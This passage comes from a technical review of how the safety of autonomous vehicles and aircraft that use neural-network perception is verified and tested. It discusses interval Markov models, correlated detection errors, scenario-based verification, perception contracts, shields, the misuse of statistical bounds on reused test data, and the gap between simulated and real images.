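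3. Widen each interval, because the detection probability changes inside the cell. For this step they fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped function of distance, to all the data. If the curve changes by δ between its highest and lowest point in the cell, they lower the bottom of the interval by δ and raise the top by δ.

Suppose a network detects the obstacle in 400 of 500 images from one of 20 cells. At 95% confidence across all cells, the interval for this cell's detection rate is roughly 74% to 85%. If the fitted curve falls from 84% at the near end of the cell to 76% at the far end, δ is 8 percentage points, and extending the interval by δ on each side gives a final interval of 66% to 93%.

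The widened interval is meant to hold at every point in the cell, not just on average, so it doesn't matter where in the cell the car spends its time.

Because the detection probabilities are intervals, the model is an interval Markov decision process. The "decisions" represent what the model does not specify, here the car's exact position within its cell. PRISM computes the lowest and highest probability that the car stops in time, across every way of resolving these decisions and every detection probability within the intervals.

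### The theorem and its unproved assumption

By the main theorem, the true probability of stopping in time lies between PRISM's two values with probability at least 1 − α over the data collection. (The last line of the published proof adds up the cells' probabilities incorrectly, but the union bound gives the stated result.) The theorem requires a conservative model of the controller and the dynamics, which standard methods provide. It also requires that the true detection probability vary within each cell by no more than the fitted logistic curve does.

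Nobody has proved this second condition. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall with distance. If a network detected cars well at 20 and 40 metres but poorly at 30, perhaps because its training images contained few cars of that apparent size, the curve would miss the dip and δ would be too small. Even if the true relation is logistic, a curve fitted to limited data may be too flat. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the condition largely held in their experiments and leave the theory to future work.

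The condition is still much weaker than assuming the curve is accurate, because the measured detections determine where each interval lies and the curve only determines how much to widen it.

### Many small cells or a few large ones

Small cells contain few images, so the statistical interval in each is wide. Large cells contain many images, but the detection probability varies more inside them, so the third step adds more. The next table shows both effects for the detection curve that Cleaveland and colleagues use in their first experiment, in which the detection probability is

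p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

at a distance of x metres. It is 95% at 5 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 18% at 50 metres. The figures assume 5,000 independent images, spread evenly over 50 metres, and an overall confidence of 95%. They apply to a cell centred on 35 metres, where the curve is steepest, and give the distance from the measured rate to either end of the interval in percentage points.

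| Width of cell | Images in cell | From limited data | From variation in the cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100 | 16.5 | 2.5 | 19 |
| 2 m | 200 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 16 |
| 5 m | 500 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 19 |
| 10 m | 1,000 | 4.1 | 24.5 | 29 |

Two-metre cells are best here. The best width shrinks with more data, because the statistical part falls while the other part stays the same. Very small cells also mean that PRISM has to analyse a larger model.

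### The braking experiments

In the first experiment, a random number generator with the detection curve above replaces the network, so the true answer is known. The second experiment uses YOLO11, a recent version of the object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 images by driving towards the Prius 500 times from about 210 metres away at a constant 6 metres per second. To find the actual risk, they then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed 330 times, so the probability of stopping in time is between 30% and 38% at 95% confidence.

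They compared their model with three simpler ones. One uses the measured detection rates unchanged, as the TaxiNet study did. Another uses the Clopper-Pearson intervals without widening them. The last takes its intervals directly from the uncertainty of the fitted logistic curve. The table shows when each model's range contained the true probability of stopping in time.

| Model | Simulated detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
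|---|---|---|
| Full method | at every cell width | at every cell width |
| Intervals without widening | only with very small cells | only with small cells |
| Measured rates only | much as in the row above | never |
| Intervals from the logistic curve | almost exact | not with small cells |

The logistic curve does well in the first experiment because the simulated detector follows exactly such a curve. The approach becomes unreliable with YOLO11, which does not follow one. Only the full method succeeded throughout, but its ranges were very wide for large cells, and a very wide range can contain the true value without narrowing it down much. In the first experiment, widening the ranges by only 70% as much was still enough, so the method may be more cautious than necessary.

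Five hundred test runs are enough to measure the risk to within four percentage points without any model, but a model can be reused when conditions change. Cleaveland and colleagues collected the images at one speed and calculated the risk at another, and they could also calculate it for a new braking rule without driving again. This works as long as detection depends only on distance and not, for example, on how far the car's nose dips when it brakes.

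The 181,000 images are also less evidence than they appear, because they come from 500 approaches. Each approach contributes about nine successive images to a five-metre cell, each taken some 60 centimetres closer to the same Prius. If detection tends to succeed or fail on all nine together, the cell contains about 500 independent results instead of 4,300. At a detection rate of 50%, the statistical interval should then extend 7 percentage points to either side instead of 2.5. The Clopper-Pearson method doesn't correct for this dependence between images.

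### When errors last

Correlation between successive images causes a bigger problem during operation. The Markov chain for TaxiNet draws each percept from the table regardless of the network's previous output. The braking model does the same with its intervals, as does *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which uses interval tables to block unsafe actions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* pairs each true state with the current estimate, so the next estimate can depend on the last one, but it draws a new environment at every step.

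If errors persist across images, a model that treats them as independent understates the risk when an accident takes several errors in a row, and overstates it when one error is enough. For example, when the aircraft is heading right, TaxiNet gets the heading wrong in 48.4% of images. If these errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is 11%, and the probability of at least one in three images is 86%. If the cause of the error lasts for all three images, both probabilities are 48%.

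The estimate for the guard has the same weakness, because it assumes that each new image is an independent draw. Under that assumption, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if the guard rejects an image because of low sun, it will probably reject the next nine too. In the extreme case, where the first rejection is always followed by nine more, the system hands over to the pilot on more than one attempt in six.

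Using an interval for the detection rate doesn't account for repeated misses of the same car. Suppose a detector never recognises one car in five because of its paint and always recognises the others. The detection rate in every cell is 80%, and the model might use an interval from 75% to 85%. Even at 75%, the model's probability of ten misses in a row is about one in a million. The actual probability is 20%, because the detector misses the same cars every time. The interval covers uncertainty about the average detection rate, but it doesn't include the rate after one miss, which is zero.

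Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, use a similar example. An automated car waits to turn left, misjudges the position of an oncoming car in several images and therefore gets its speed wrong. If rain causes the errors, Salay and colleagues treat them as independent. If the oncoming car has a reflective surface, the same error will recur in every image. They propose calculating the risk as a sum over hazardous situations, in which each term is the product

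The frequency of crashes caused by perception errors in a given situation is how often the situation occurs, multiplied by how often a dangerous sequence of errors occurs in it, multiplied by how often such a sequence ends in a crash.

The middle factor is a sum over conditions such as rain, glare or reflective paint, and each condition has its own formula for converting single-image error rates into the rate of dangerous sequences. One such formula multiplies the single-image rates, but engineers may use it only for conditions where the errors are independent. The scheme makes the independence assumption explicit, but engineers still have to find the right formula for every other condition.

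Driving simulations confirm that the duration of errors can matter more than their number. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the perception component of Apollo, an open-source driving program, with an error model that switches at random between detecting the vehicle ahead and missing it. The simulations varied the share of time in which the vehicle was detected (the detection rate) and the average time between switches, up to ten seconds. Raising the detection rate prevented collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

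A test with a pedestrian crossing the road gave the opposite result. Apollo detected the pedestrian in every image but sometimes failed to match them to the person in earlier images. Each time, it had to start estimating the pedestrian's speed again. When this happened in about half of the images, Apollo couldn't predict the pedestrian's path and didn't brake. Frequent short errors were the dangerous ones here, so an engineer can't assume that modelling the longest possible errors gives a conservative result.

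The errors of real detectors also appear to be linked over time. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the internal activity of a 3D object detector to estimate whether the detector is missing something. On recorded street scenes, the monitor predicted failures half a second or more ahead almost as well as it detected current ones, and its accuracy fell only modestly up to 1.5 seconds ahead. Such predictions would be impossible if each failure were independent of the previous images. However, the study tests only one detector, and its labels record whether the detector missed an object but not which one. Part of the link may therefore come from crowded scenes in which the detector misses different objects one after another.

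A two-state error model like that of Piazzoni and colleagues would fit into a Markov chain, with "currently seeing" and "currently not seeing" as extra states. Engineers would then have to measure how long errors last, which requires video, not just single images.

### Separate tables for separate conditions

If a lasting condition such as poor light causes the errors, engineers can also make a separate table of error rates for each condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does this for TaxiNet by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight in the dark, the network classified its heading as left in 621 images and got both position and heading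 correct in only 499. The dangerous path in the earlier calculation begins with this heading error.

Watson and colleagues call a stretch of 20 steps in one condition a scenario. For each scenario and each starting state i, PRISM computes the probability bᵢ that the aircraft reaches an error state, and the probability Aᵢⱼ that it is still safe and ends in state j. Two scenarios in a row then fail with probability

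bᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · b′ⱼ,

where b′ belongs to the second scenario. The aircraft either fails in the first scenario, or survives it in some state j and fails from there. Once PRISM has analysed each scenario, which took 80 seconds in total for TaxiNet, this formula gives the risk for any sequence almost at once. Unlike the earlier study, this one uses a joint table for position and heading.

The next table gives the risk over 40 steps. In the middle column, the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight. In the right-hand column, it has at least a 90% chance of starting in the far-right cell. Both calculations assign the remaining 10% to the worst possible state. "Mixed" means that the light is chosen at random at every step, in proportion to the numbers of bright and dark images, as in a model with a single table.

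| Light | Start at centre | Start at far right |
|---|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| mixed | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The mixed model is roughly right as an overall average. TaxiNet's accuracy on bright images, on dark images and overall implies that about 43% of the images are bright. If 43% of trips took place entirely in bright light and the rest entirely in the dark, the average risk from a centred start would be about 33%, compared with 30.7% in the mixed model. But each trip's risk would be either 3%, in bright light, or 55%, in the dark, and an airport that knew this could restrict the system to bright conditions.

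Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for cases where nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. It requires a set of starting distributions with two properties: every scenario that starts from the set fails with a probability of at most ε, and the aircraft that survive are again distributed in a way that belongs to the set. After k scenarios in any order, the probability of failure is then at most

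1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

They find such a set with ε = 0.306 when bright and dark scenarios can occur in any order. The bound on the risk is then 52% over two scenarios and 97% over ten, so it offers no useful assurance. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be 0.01 with a suitable start, which limits the risk over ten scenarios to 9.6%.

The other example is a model racing car that steers by LiDAR, with left turns, right turns and straight sections as the scenarios. From a good start, the risk is 6.9% for four right turns in a row and 33.8% for four left turns, so the same car is much safer on a clockwise track. The bound that holds for any order of scenarios is again loose. For tracks made of right turns and straight sections, it uses ε = 0.13 and gives a risk of 43% over four scenarios, compared with the 6.9% calculated for four right turns.

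This method removes the independence assumption only between scenarios. Within a scenario, each percept is still drawn independently from the table, so an expert has to anticipate errors that persist because of, say, a puddle or a reflection and define a separate condition for each. Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute figures "with a grain of salt" because their models are so coarse.

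They also return to point estimates without confidence intervals, so errors that never occurred in the data again count as impossible. For the racing car, the calculated risk on straight sections is exactly zero, so the formula above gives zero for any number of straight sections. But this result comes from a table with about 1,000 test observations per state, and an error that never appears in 1,000 observations may still have a rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence.

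## What can be done when the actual network falls outside the approximation?

An engineer who finds too many percepts outside the approximation can look for the conditions that cause them and retrain the network, or restrict the safety claim to conditions in which the network does better. Another option is to make the controller allow for the network's errors. If test data guides any of these changes, the same data may no longer support the original bound.

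### Searching for failures

Random sampling estimates how often a network fails under a stated distribution, but it is a slow way to find the conditions under which the network fails. Engineers therefore also use directed search, which chooses each new test based on earlier results. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) calls the systematic search for inputs that violate a specification "falsification".

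Directed search doesn't by itself give a failure rate. Suppose a network fails only when the sun is in one narrow band of the sky, which happens in one in 1,000 random scenes. A thousand random tests then find one failure on average. A search that moves towards near misses might find 400 in the same number of tests, but this 40% mostly reflects how the search chooses scenes. Reweighting the tests, as in importance sampling, can recover a rate if the tester knows how likely the search was to pick each scene. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that they are rare, because it may have missed the scenes where the network fails.

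*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for both kinds of test. The engineer describes what may vary in a scene, and VerifAI picks values, runs the whole closed loop in a simulator and scores each run by how clearly it met or violated the requirement. Some samplers ignore the scores, while others shift towards values that scored badly. In one example, a directed search varied the positions and colours of objects around a simulated car. It found that the car's network missed traffic cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lane too late and crashed.

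Reports of such searches don't always make clear whether their numbers are failure rates. In another example, a controller that balances a pole on a cart failed in 38 of 1,000 tests (3.8%). Dreossi and colleagues describe these tests as guided by the score in one place and as random in another. The 3.8% is a failure rate only if the tests were random.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied VerifAI to Boeing's TaxiNet. Each simulated run lasted 30 seconds and started up to 8 metres from the centre line. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of over 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. These are true rates only for the sampled distribution, which weights every daylight hour equally and has rain in a third of the runs.

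Plotting the scores against time, weather and position revealed several causes. The network did badly in the early morning, where another runway crossed the first, and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. The afternoon failures disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. They then repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate. All of these runs met the requirement, so the network caused the failures rather than the controller.

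Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on images from the same varied scenario. In about 4,000 runs, the new version met the requirement 82% of the time and left the runway 3.9% of the time. A version trained on more evenly spread samples met the requirement 83% of the time and left the runway 0.6% of the time, although it still failed at the intersection. A retrained network needs a new test because the old counts came from a different network.

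### Removing conditions from the claim

If retraining isn't enough, engineers can restrict the safety claim. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, automate this for aircraft that land by camera. They use a perception contract, which is an approximation M with two properties: the actual percepts conform to it, and it suffices to prove the system safe. Both need to hold only for a chosen set of starting states and environments, and the algorithm narrows these sets until it finds a contract:

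1. Draw states and environments at random and run the network on the images. Fit a function for the centre of M(x), then a function for its radius, so that a chosen share of the percepts falls inside.
2. Compute all the states the aircraft can reach if every percept may lie anywhere in M(x).
3. If these states stay within the requirement, stop. If at some time they all lie outside it, report the starting states and environments as a counterexample. If only some lie outside, split the set of starting states in two, remove environments in which the percepts are far from the truth, and return to step 1.

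The data determine the radius here, unlike in the lane-keeping study, so the safety proof may fail. Removing difficult environments helps because their large errors no longer widen M. Using smaller sets of starting states also helps because it shrinks the reachable sets.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two simulated aircraft. The first approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away at a height of 120 metres. Its network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position and orientation. The second is a drone that flies through a series of gates. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions and gives more weight to those that fit the camera image.

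| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities in the state | 6 | 12 |
| Varying conditions | ambient light, angle of the sun | fog, ambient light |
| Refinements needed | 12 | 23 |
| Target for conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conforming share of the fitting data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conforming share in new runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| New runs that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
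| Violations in removed environments | 8 of 10 runs | 19 of 20 runs |

The last row is good evidence that the algorithm removed the right environments. The algorithm also found a pattern that an engineer might have missed. At certain sun angles, glare hid the key points and the landing system failed in near-normal ambient light, though it worked in dimmer light. When the aircraft could start landing from a wider range of heights, the algorithm returned a counterexample instead of a contract, and all 30 simulated runs from that counterexample violated the requirement.

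The safety proof applies only if every percept conforms to the contract, so it covers less than the table suggests. In the 30 new landings, 410 of 30,000 percepts fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. One landing left the computed reachable set but still met the requirement. The direct evidence for safety therefore comes from the runs. At 90% confidence, the 30 safe landings give an upper bound of 7.4% on the failure probability, and the drone's 20 safe flights give an upper bound of 10.9%.

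Another weakness of the drone's contract is that the particle filter uses earlier images, which violates the theory's assumption that the current state and environment alone determine the percept. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the planned path, which makes the data more realistic but ties the contract to that path.

Astorga and colleagues refine the contract's shape instead of removing environments. A learning program proposes a logical formula that includes all the recorded percepts, and a verifier checks whether the formula preserves the invariant. If it doesn't, the verifier returns a harmful percept that the formula allows, and the program proposes another formula. This works only if all the recorded percepts are harmless.

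### Contracts that mark out an operating domain

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extend the method from safety to stability, which here means that the aircraft returns to its planned path. They use a Lyapunov function V, a measure of the aircraft's deviation that works like energy. If V keeps falling whenever the aircraft is outside a target region, the aircraft approaches that region. The contract must therefore satisfy

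∇V(x) · f(x, z) ≤ −W(x)

for every state x outside the target region and every percept z in M(x). Here f gives the rate at which the state changes, so the left side is the rate of change of V, and W is positive outside the target.

The algorithm fits a contract as before and divides the state space into a fine grid. In each grid cell, a program called CROWN computes an upper bound on the rate of change of V. If the bound isn't negative everywhere outside the target, the algorithm removes environments and fits a new contract. The environments that remain form the operating domain. The method found a contract and a domain for rendered images with varying light and sun, and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare with varying light and snow.

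The target region avoids the problem that the first lane-keeping invariant had with centred cars. For the landing aircraft, the region is V ≤ 6.48, which corresponds to a position error of up to 3.6 metres if the orientation is correct. V may rise and fall inside this region.

The condition guarantees very little about when the aircraft reaches the target. The study sets W, the minimum rate at which V must fall, to 0.001 per second. An aircraft five metres off its path has V = 12.5, and at that rate V would take about 100 minutes to fall to 6.48. The approach lasts less than four minutes. V may well fall much faster in practice, but a proof about landing would need a larger W or a time limit.

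### Acting on the worst plausible state

A contract describes which percepts a true state may produce. In operation the controller has the opposite problem, because it knows the percept but not the state. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) }.

M⁻¹(y) is the set of all states that could have produced the percept y. Suppose the network reports a vehicle 20 metres ahead in fog, and the contract allows this percept at any true distance from 14 to 24 metres. The controller then acts as if the distance were 14 metres. In general, it acts as if the system were in the riskiest state that lies in both M⁻¹(y) and the safe invariant.

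The theorem guarantees that the car stays in the invariant under two main conditions. The set must always contain the true state, and any control action that is safe in one state must also be safe in every less risky state. The second condition is plausible for braking but doubtful for steering. Miao and colleagues use distance from the lane centre as an example of risk, but a car at the left edge must steer right, which would be wrong for a car almost as close to the right edge.

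In practice, they approximate the inverse of a contract by training a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, on 5,000 pairs of percepts and true states, then querying it repeatedly to get a set of plausible states. This correction made 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios safe. Those 33 took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the improvement didn't come simply from overly cautious driving.

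The correction rescued all 15 scenarios with one steering controller, 12 with another and only 6 with a third. Miao and colleagues attribute the twelve failures to true states outside the learned sets. This may be right, since each controller takes the car to different states, but the doubtful steering condition could also have contributed.

### Measuring again when the error may be large

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn the inverse directly and let the controller postpone its decision. Their quadcopter must find a landing pad by camera and switch off its motors within a 10 by 10 by 5 centimetre box at the pad. The camera and the system that tracks the quadcopter aren't synchronised, so the estimated pad position is often wrong.

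A neural network receives the quadcopter's state and the estimated pad position, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position or are unnecessarily large. If the ellipsoid fits in the box, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies to the ellipsoid's edge and measures again. If the final ellipsoid contains the true position, the quadcopter is certain to land within the box.

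The quadcopter landed safely in all ten trials, while a simpler version that always relied on its first measurement landed safely only one time in ten. Ten successes show only that the failure probability is at most 21%, at 90% confidence, but the difference between the two versions is convincing.

In a separate test flight, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. When Sun and colleagues increased the camera's delay without retraining, the rate rose to 11.05%. Even without the added delay, the probability of a bad landing could be much higher than 0.19%, because the quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid is small. If one measurement in 100 gives a small enough ellipsoid and all the misses are among these, 19% of landings go wrong. A guarantee for landings would need an error rate for small ellipsoids alone.

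### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield sits between the controller and the machine and blocks risky actions. Scarbro and colleagues use a shield that, for a known state, allows an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within five steps is at most λ, assuming the machine acts as safely as possible afterwards. Because the network is imperfect, they use conformal prediction to turn each percept into a set of plausible states. The shield then allows an action only if it would allow it in every state in the set.

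In an invented example, a taxiing aircraft might be in the centre or near the right edge. Turning left is safe in both places, but going straight is safe only in the centre, so the shield allows only the left turn. If the aircraft might also be near the left edge, no action is safe in all three places, and it needs a fallback, such as stopping or calling a human operator.

Scarbro and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on a taxiway, using 5,500 images and coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher coverage made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but the larger sets left it stuck more often. At 95% coverage, the robot completed its run more often than with a shield that treated the network's output as correct, but at the higher levels it often did worse. PRISM calculated these results from a table of error rates, so they again depend on the assumption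 that errors are independent.

The formal guarantee is weak. With perfect perception, and if the machine never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

Even with λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in the experiment, the bound is 41% after five steps and 96% after 30. Scarbro and colleagues establish no such bound for an imperfect network, because the shield changes which images the camera records. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded robot, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work.

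*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* avoids this problem by estimating error rates separately for each state. A new controller may visit the left edge more often without changing how often the network misreads images taken there. This holds only if the error rate is uniform within a cell.

This shield also remembers past percepts. It tracks a range of probabilities for each state and updates it after every image. Suppose the machine is on the left with a probability between 40% and 60%, and otherwise on the right. The network reports "left" with a probability of 70–90% if this is true and 20–40% if it isn't. After a "left" report, Bayes' rule gives a lowest probability of

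0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 53.8%,

and the highest is 87.1%. If an action is safe only on the left and the shield demands a probability of at least 60%, it blocks the action.

The guarantee depends on the measured intervals containing all the true error rates, which they do with a chosen confidence. When the intervals contain them, every action that passes the shield meets a stated lower limit on safety over a fixed number of steps. The calculation is too slow for the largest of the four test problems. A faster version checks only a sample of the possible probabilities, so it may miss the worst case and lacks this guarantee.

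### Why used test data can't support the same bound

The bounds on precision hold only for an approximation that was final before the test, and breaking this rule can make them badly wrong.

A precision bound can be wrong if it is computed from the same images used to set the approximation's radii. Suppose an engineer divides the state space into 30 equally likely cells, draws ten images in each, and sets each cell's radius to the largest error among its ten images. All 300 percepts then lie inside the approximation, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to them would give a lower bound of 93.8% on the precision, with 90% confidence. But a new error exceeds the largest of ten earlier ones with probability 1/11, so the precision is only about 91% on average, and the bound would be false more than nine times out of ten.

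How much the fit weakens the statistical guarantee depends on how many quantities it can adjust. If the centre is fixed in advance and the data determine only one radius for the whole state space, the exact binomial bound still holds. Conformal prediction relies on the same fact, since its calibration data determine only one threshold. Each additional adjustable quantity lets the approximation fit the sample's random variation more closely.

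Discarding the environments with the most failures can also make the estimated failure rate too low. Suppose a network fails on 10% of images in every environment. An engineer tests 1,000 environments with 20 images each and discards the 200 with the most failures. The network fails on about 7.6% of the remaining images, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper limit of 8.4% on the failure rate at 90% confidence. The true rate is still 10%, because the discarded environments had more failures only by chance.

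Both problems occur in the landing study. Li and colleagues calculate that about 34,500 samples with a measured conformance of 91% establish an actual conformance of 90% with 99.9% confidence. But the algorithm fits the radius to the same samples, choosing it so that 91% of them fall inside, so the 91% is chosen rather than measured. With so many samples and a simple enough fit, the error is probably small, but their proof doesn't show this. The Lyapunov study states the same kind of bound on its fitting data.

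Their main algorithm avoids the second problem by drawing new samples each time it removes environments. But in a separate check of how the contract changes, they started with 80,000 stored samples and removed the environments with large errors. After three rounds, 71,215 samples remained and the measured conformance had risen from 85.9% to 87.5%. After six rounds, 62,638 remained and it had reached 89.1%. They applied the original bound each time. The rise may be partly real and partly a result of removing unlucky samples.

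### Fresh data or a wider margin

The simplest remedy is to finalise the approximation and the list of environments, then draw new test images. The usual bounds then hold, however the engineer arrived at the approximation. If the engineer uses the result to refine the approximation again, the next test needs another new set of images.

Where new data are expensive, a wider margin can account for the choices. If the engineer chooses among K possibilities that were fixed in advance, dividing the error probability by K gives a margin of

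√(ln(K/δ) / 2N).

With 100 patches of environments to keep or remove, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices. Accounting for all of them would raise the margin for the 62,638 remaining samples in the landing study from 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points. The measured 89.1% would still support the 85% target, but only if the contract didn't itself depend on these samples.

A neural network with continuous weights has infinitely many possible settings, so the correction depends on the network's complexity instead. The theorem by Sun and colleagues includes the correction term (12L/α)·√(p/N), where p is the number of weights, N is the number of samples, L measures how sensitive the result is to the weights, and α is a training setting. Their network has roughly 10,000 weights and 5,000 training samples, so unless L/α is below about 0.06, the term exceeds 1 and the bound is useless. The separate test flight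 is much better evidence, although measurements from one flight aren't independent.

| Study | Test data not used for fitting | Statistical bound |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, landing and drone | 30 and 20 new runs | calculated only on the fitting data |
| Miao and colleagues | new scenarios | none |
| Sun and colleagues | a new flight | corrected for fitting, but probably too loose |
| Scarbro and colleagues | separate calibration and test images | valid for images like the calibration images |
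| *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* | labelled images, only counted | valid for all error rates together |

The landing study's 30 new runs could give a valid bound without further simulation if the bound counted runs instead of percepts. The interval method needs no second data set as long as its cells are fixed before the errors are counted and the labelled images played no part in training the network, because the method only counts errors and fits nothing to the data.

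## Do results from simulated images hold for real cameras?

New test images restore a statistical bound only for images of the same kind, and most of the studies described so far used images from a simulator, such as Gazebo for the lane-keeping car and CARLA for the braking tests. A simulator sets the car's position and heading, so the exact distance and heading are known for every image, and testers can choose any state and lighting. Collecting the lane-keeping study's images on a real road would take many trips at dawn and some dangerous driving, because some images are taken with the car a metre off centre and pointing outwards.

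The resulting guarantee applies to rendered images. The test bounds how often h(ŝ(x, e)) lies outside M(x), where ŝ(x, e) is the image the simulator draws for state x and environment e. The real car instead computes h(s(x, e)), where s is its actual camera.

### More images from the same simulator

Suppose that a network fails on exactly 0.1% of simulated images. On the real road it does equally well, except that 5% of images contain reflections from a wet surface, which the simulator doesn't draw, and the network fails on 20% of those. The real failure rate is then

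0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%.

The next table shows the exact binomial bound that a tester would typically get from the simulator.

| Simulated images | Failures | Upper bound, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.39% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.104% |

The first bound holds on the real road only because it is so loose. The others are too low, the last by a factor of ten. The calculation is correct, but its 90% confidence applies only to simulated images. Testing a thousand real images would reveal the problem, because about eleven would fail instead of the one expected from simulation.

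*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a 2026 survey, advises testers to separate variability within the simulation from uncertainty about how well the simulation matches reality. It finds that existing methods give no general confidence score for simulated results.

Developers often vary the simulator's colours, textures and physics at random during training, hoping that the real world will look like one more variation. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) calls this the standard tool for dealing with the differences between simulation and reality, but notes that it does not guarantee safety in deployment. In the example above, it would help only if the variations included something like a wet reflection.

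### A small generator in place of the camera

Another approach is to train a neural network to generate the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues did this for a Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). Their image generator is small enough for verification software to analyse together with the network that processes the images.

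The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two "latent" variables for whatever else changes the picture, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. It returns a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, the size that the taxiing network uses. Joining the two networks gives a single function from four numbers to an estimated position and heading, from which a simple formula calculates the steering angle. The proof then has three steps:

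1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 strips each, which gives 16,384 cells, each 17 centimetres wide and about half a degree across.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that any state in the cell and any values of the latent variables can produce.
3. Use the dynamics to find every cell that the aircraft could enter next. A cell is safe if no chain of such moves leads off the runway.

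The proof covers every starting position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. It is inconclusive for an aircraft that is near the edge and pointing outwards. It also shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error within 10 degrees reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

A proof that uses an image generator is a stronger result than a count of successful runs, but it holds only for images that the generator can produce. One of the small generators that Katz and colleagues trained appeared to produce only views between two dashes of the centre line, so a proof with it would have left out every view of a dash. They instead used one that they had trained to imitate a larger generator.

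To check a generator G, they took each training image oᵢ, with its known state sᵢ, and computed the distance to the nearest image that the generator can draw for that state:

dᵢ = min over z of ‖G(z, sᵢ) − oᵢ‖,

where z stands for the latent variables. Recall is the share of training images for which this distance is below a chosen limit. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from black to white, though the difference is usually spread over the whole image. Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, presents this validation as the third step of the method, after training the generator and proving safety.

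High recall supports the proof but doesn't extend it to the training images. The proof covers the generated image, and the taxiing network might respond differently to a training image 0.5 away from it. The recall check also uses the images that trained the generator, so it can't show how well the generator covers new ones.

Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the latent variables after the first verification results, because the generator drew faulty images near the ends of the range. Each variable now runs from −0.8 to 0.8 instead of −1 to 1, which removes 36% of the possible combinations. They report that this barely changed recall, but the proof now covers a set of images chosen partly in response to earlier results.

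The 10,000 training images came from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and show a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The proof therefore connects the network to a second simulator rather than to a camera. The method would work the same way with photographs if each came with an accurate position and heading, but the photographs would also have to include all the weather, light and skid marks that the safety claim covers.

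### Streets reconstructed from recordings

Simulators can also build scenes from recordings of real places. The leading technique in 2026 is Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the photographs, and can then draw the scene from new viewpoints in real time.

The images are much closer to photographs than those of older simulators. *REAP* (2026), a study of automated parking, notes that CARLA's hand-built objects look noticeably different from real ones, which makes it hard to transfer a network directly to a real car. It also reports a lack of simulators that combine realistic images with realistic vehicle physics. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing simulators must trade visual quality against speed and against the freedom to add or move other road users. Its simulator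 separates the parts of the scene to reduce this trade-off.

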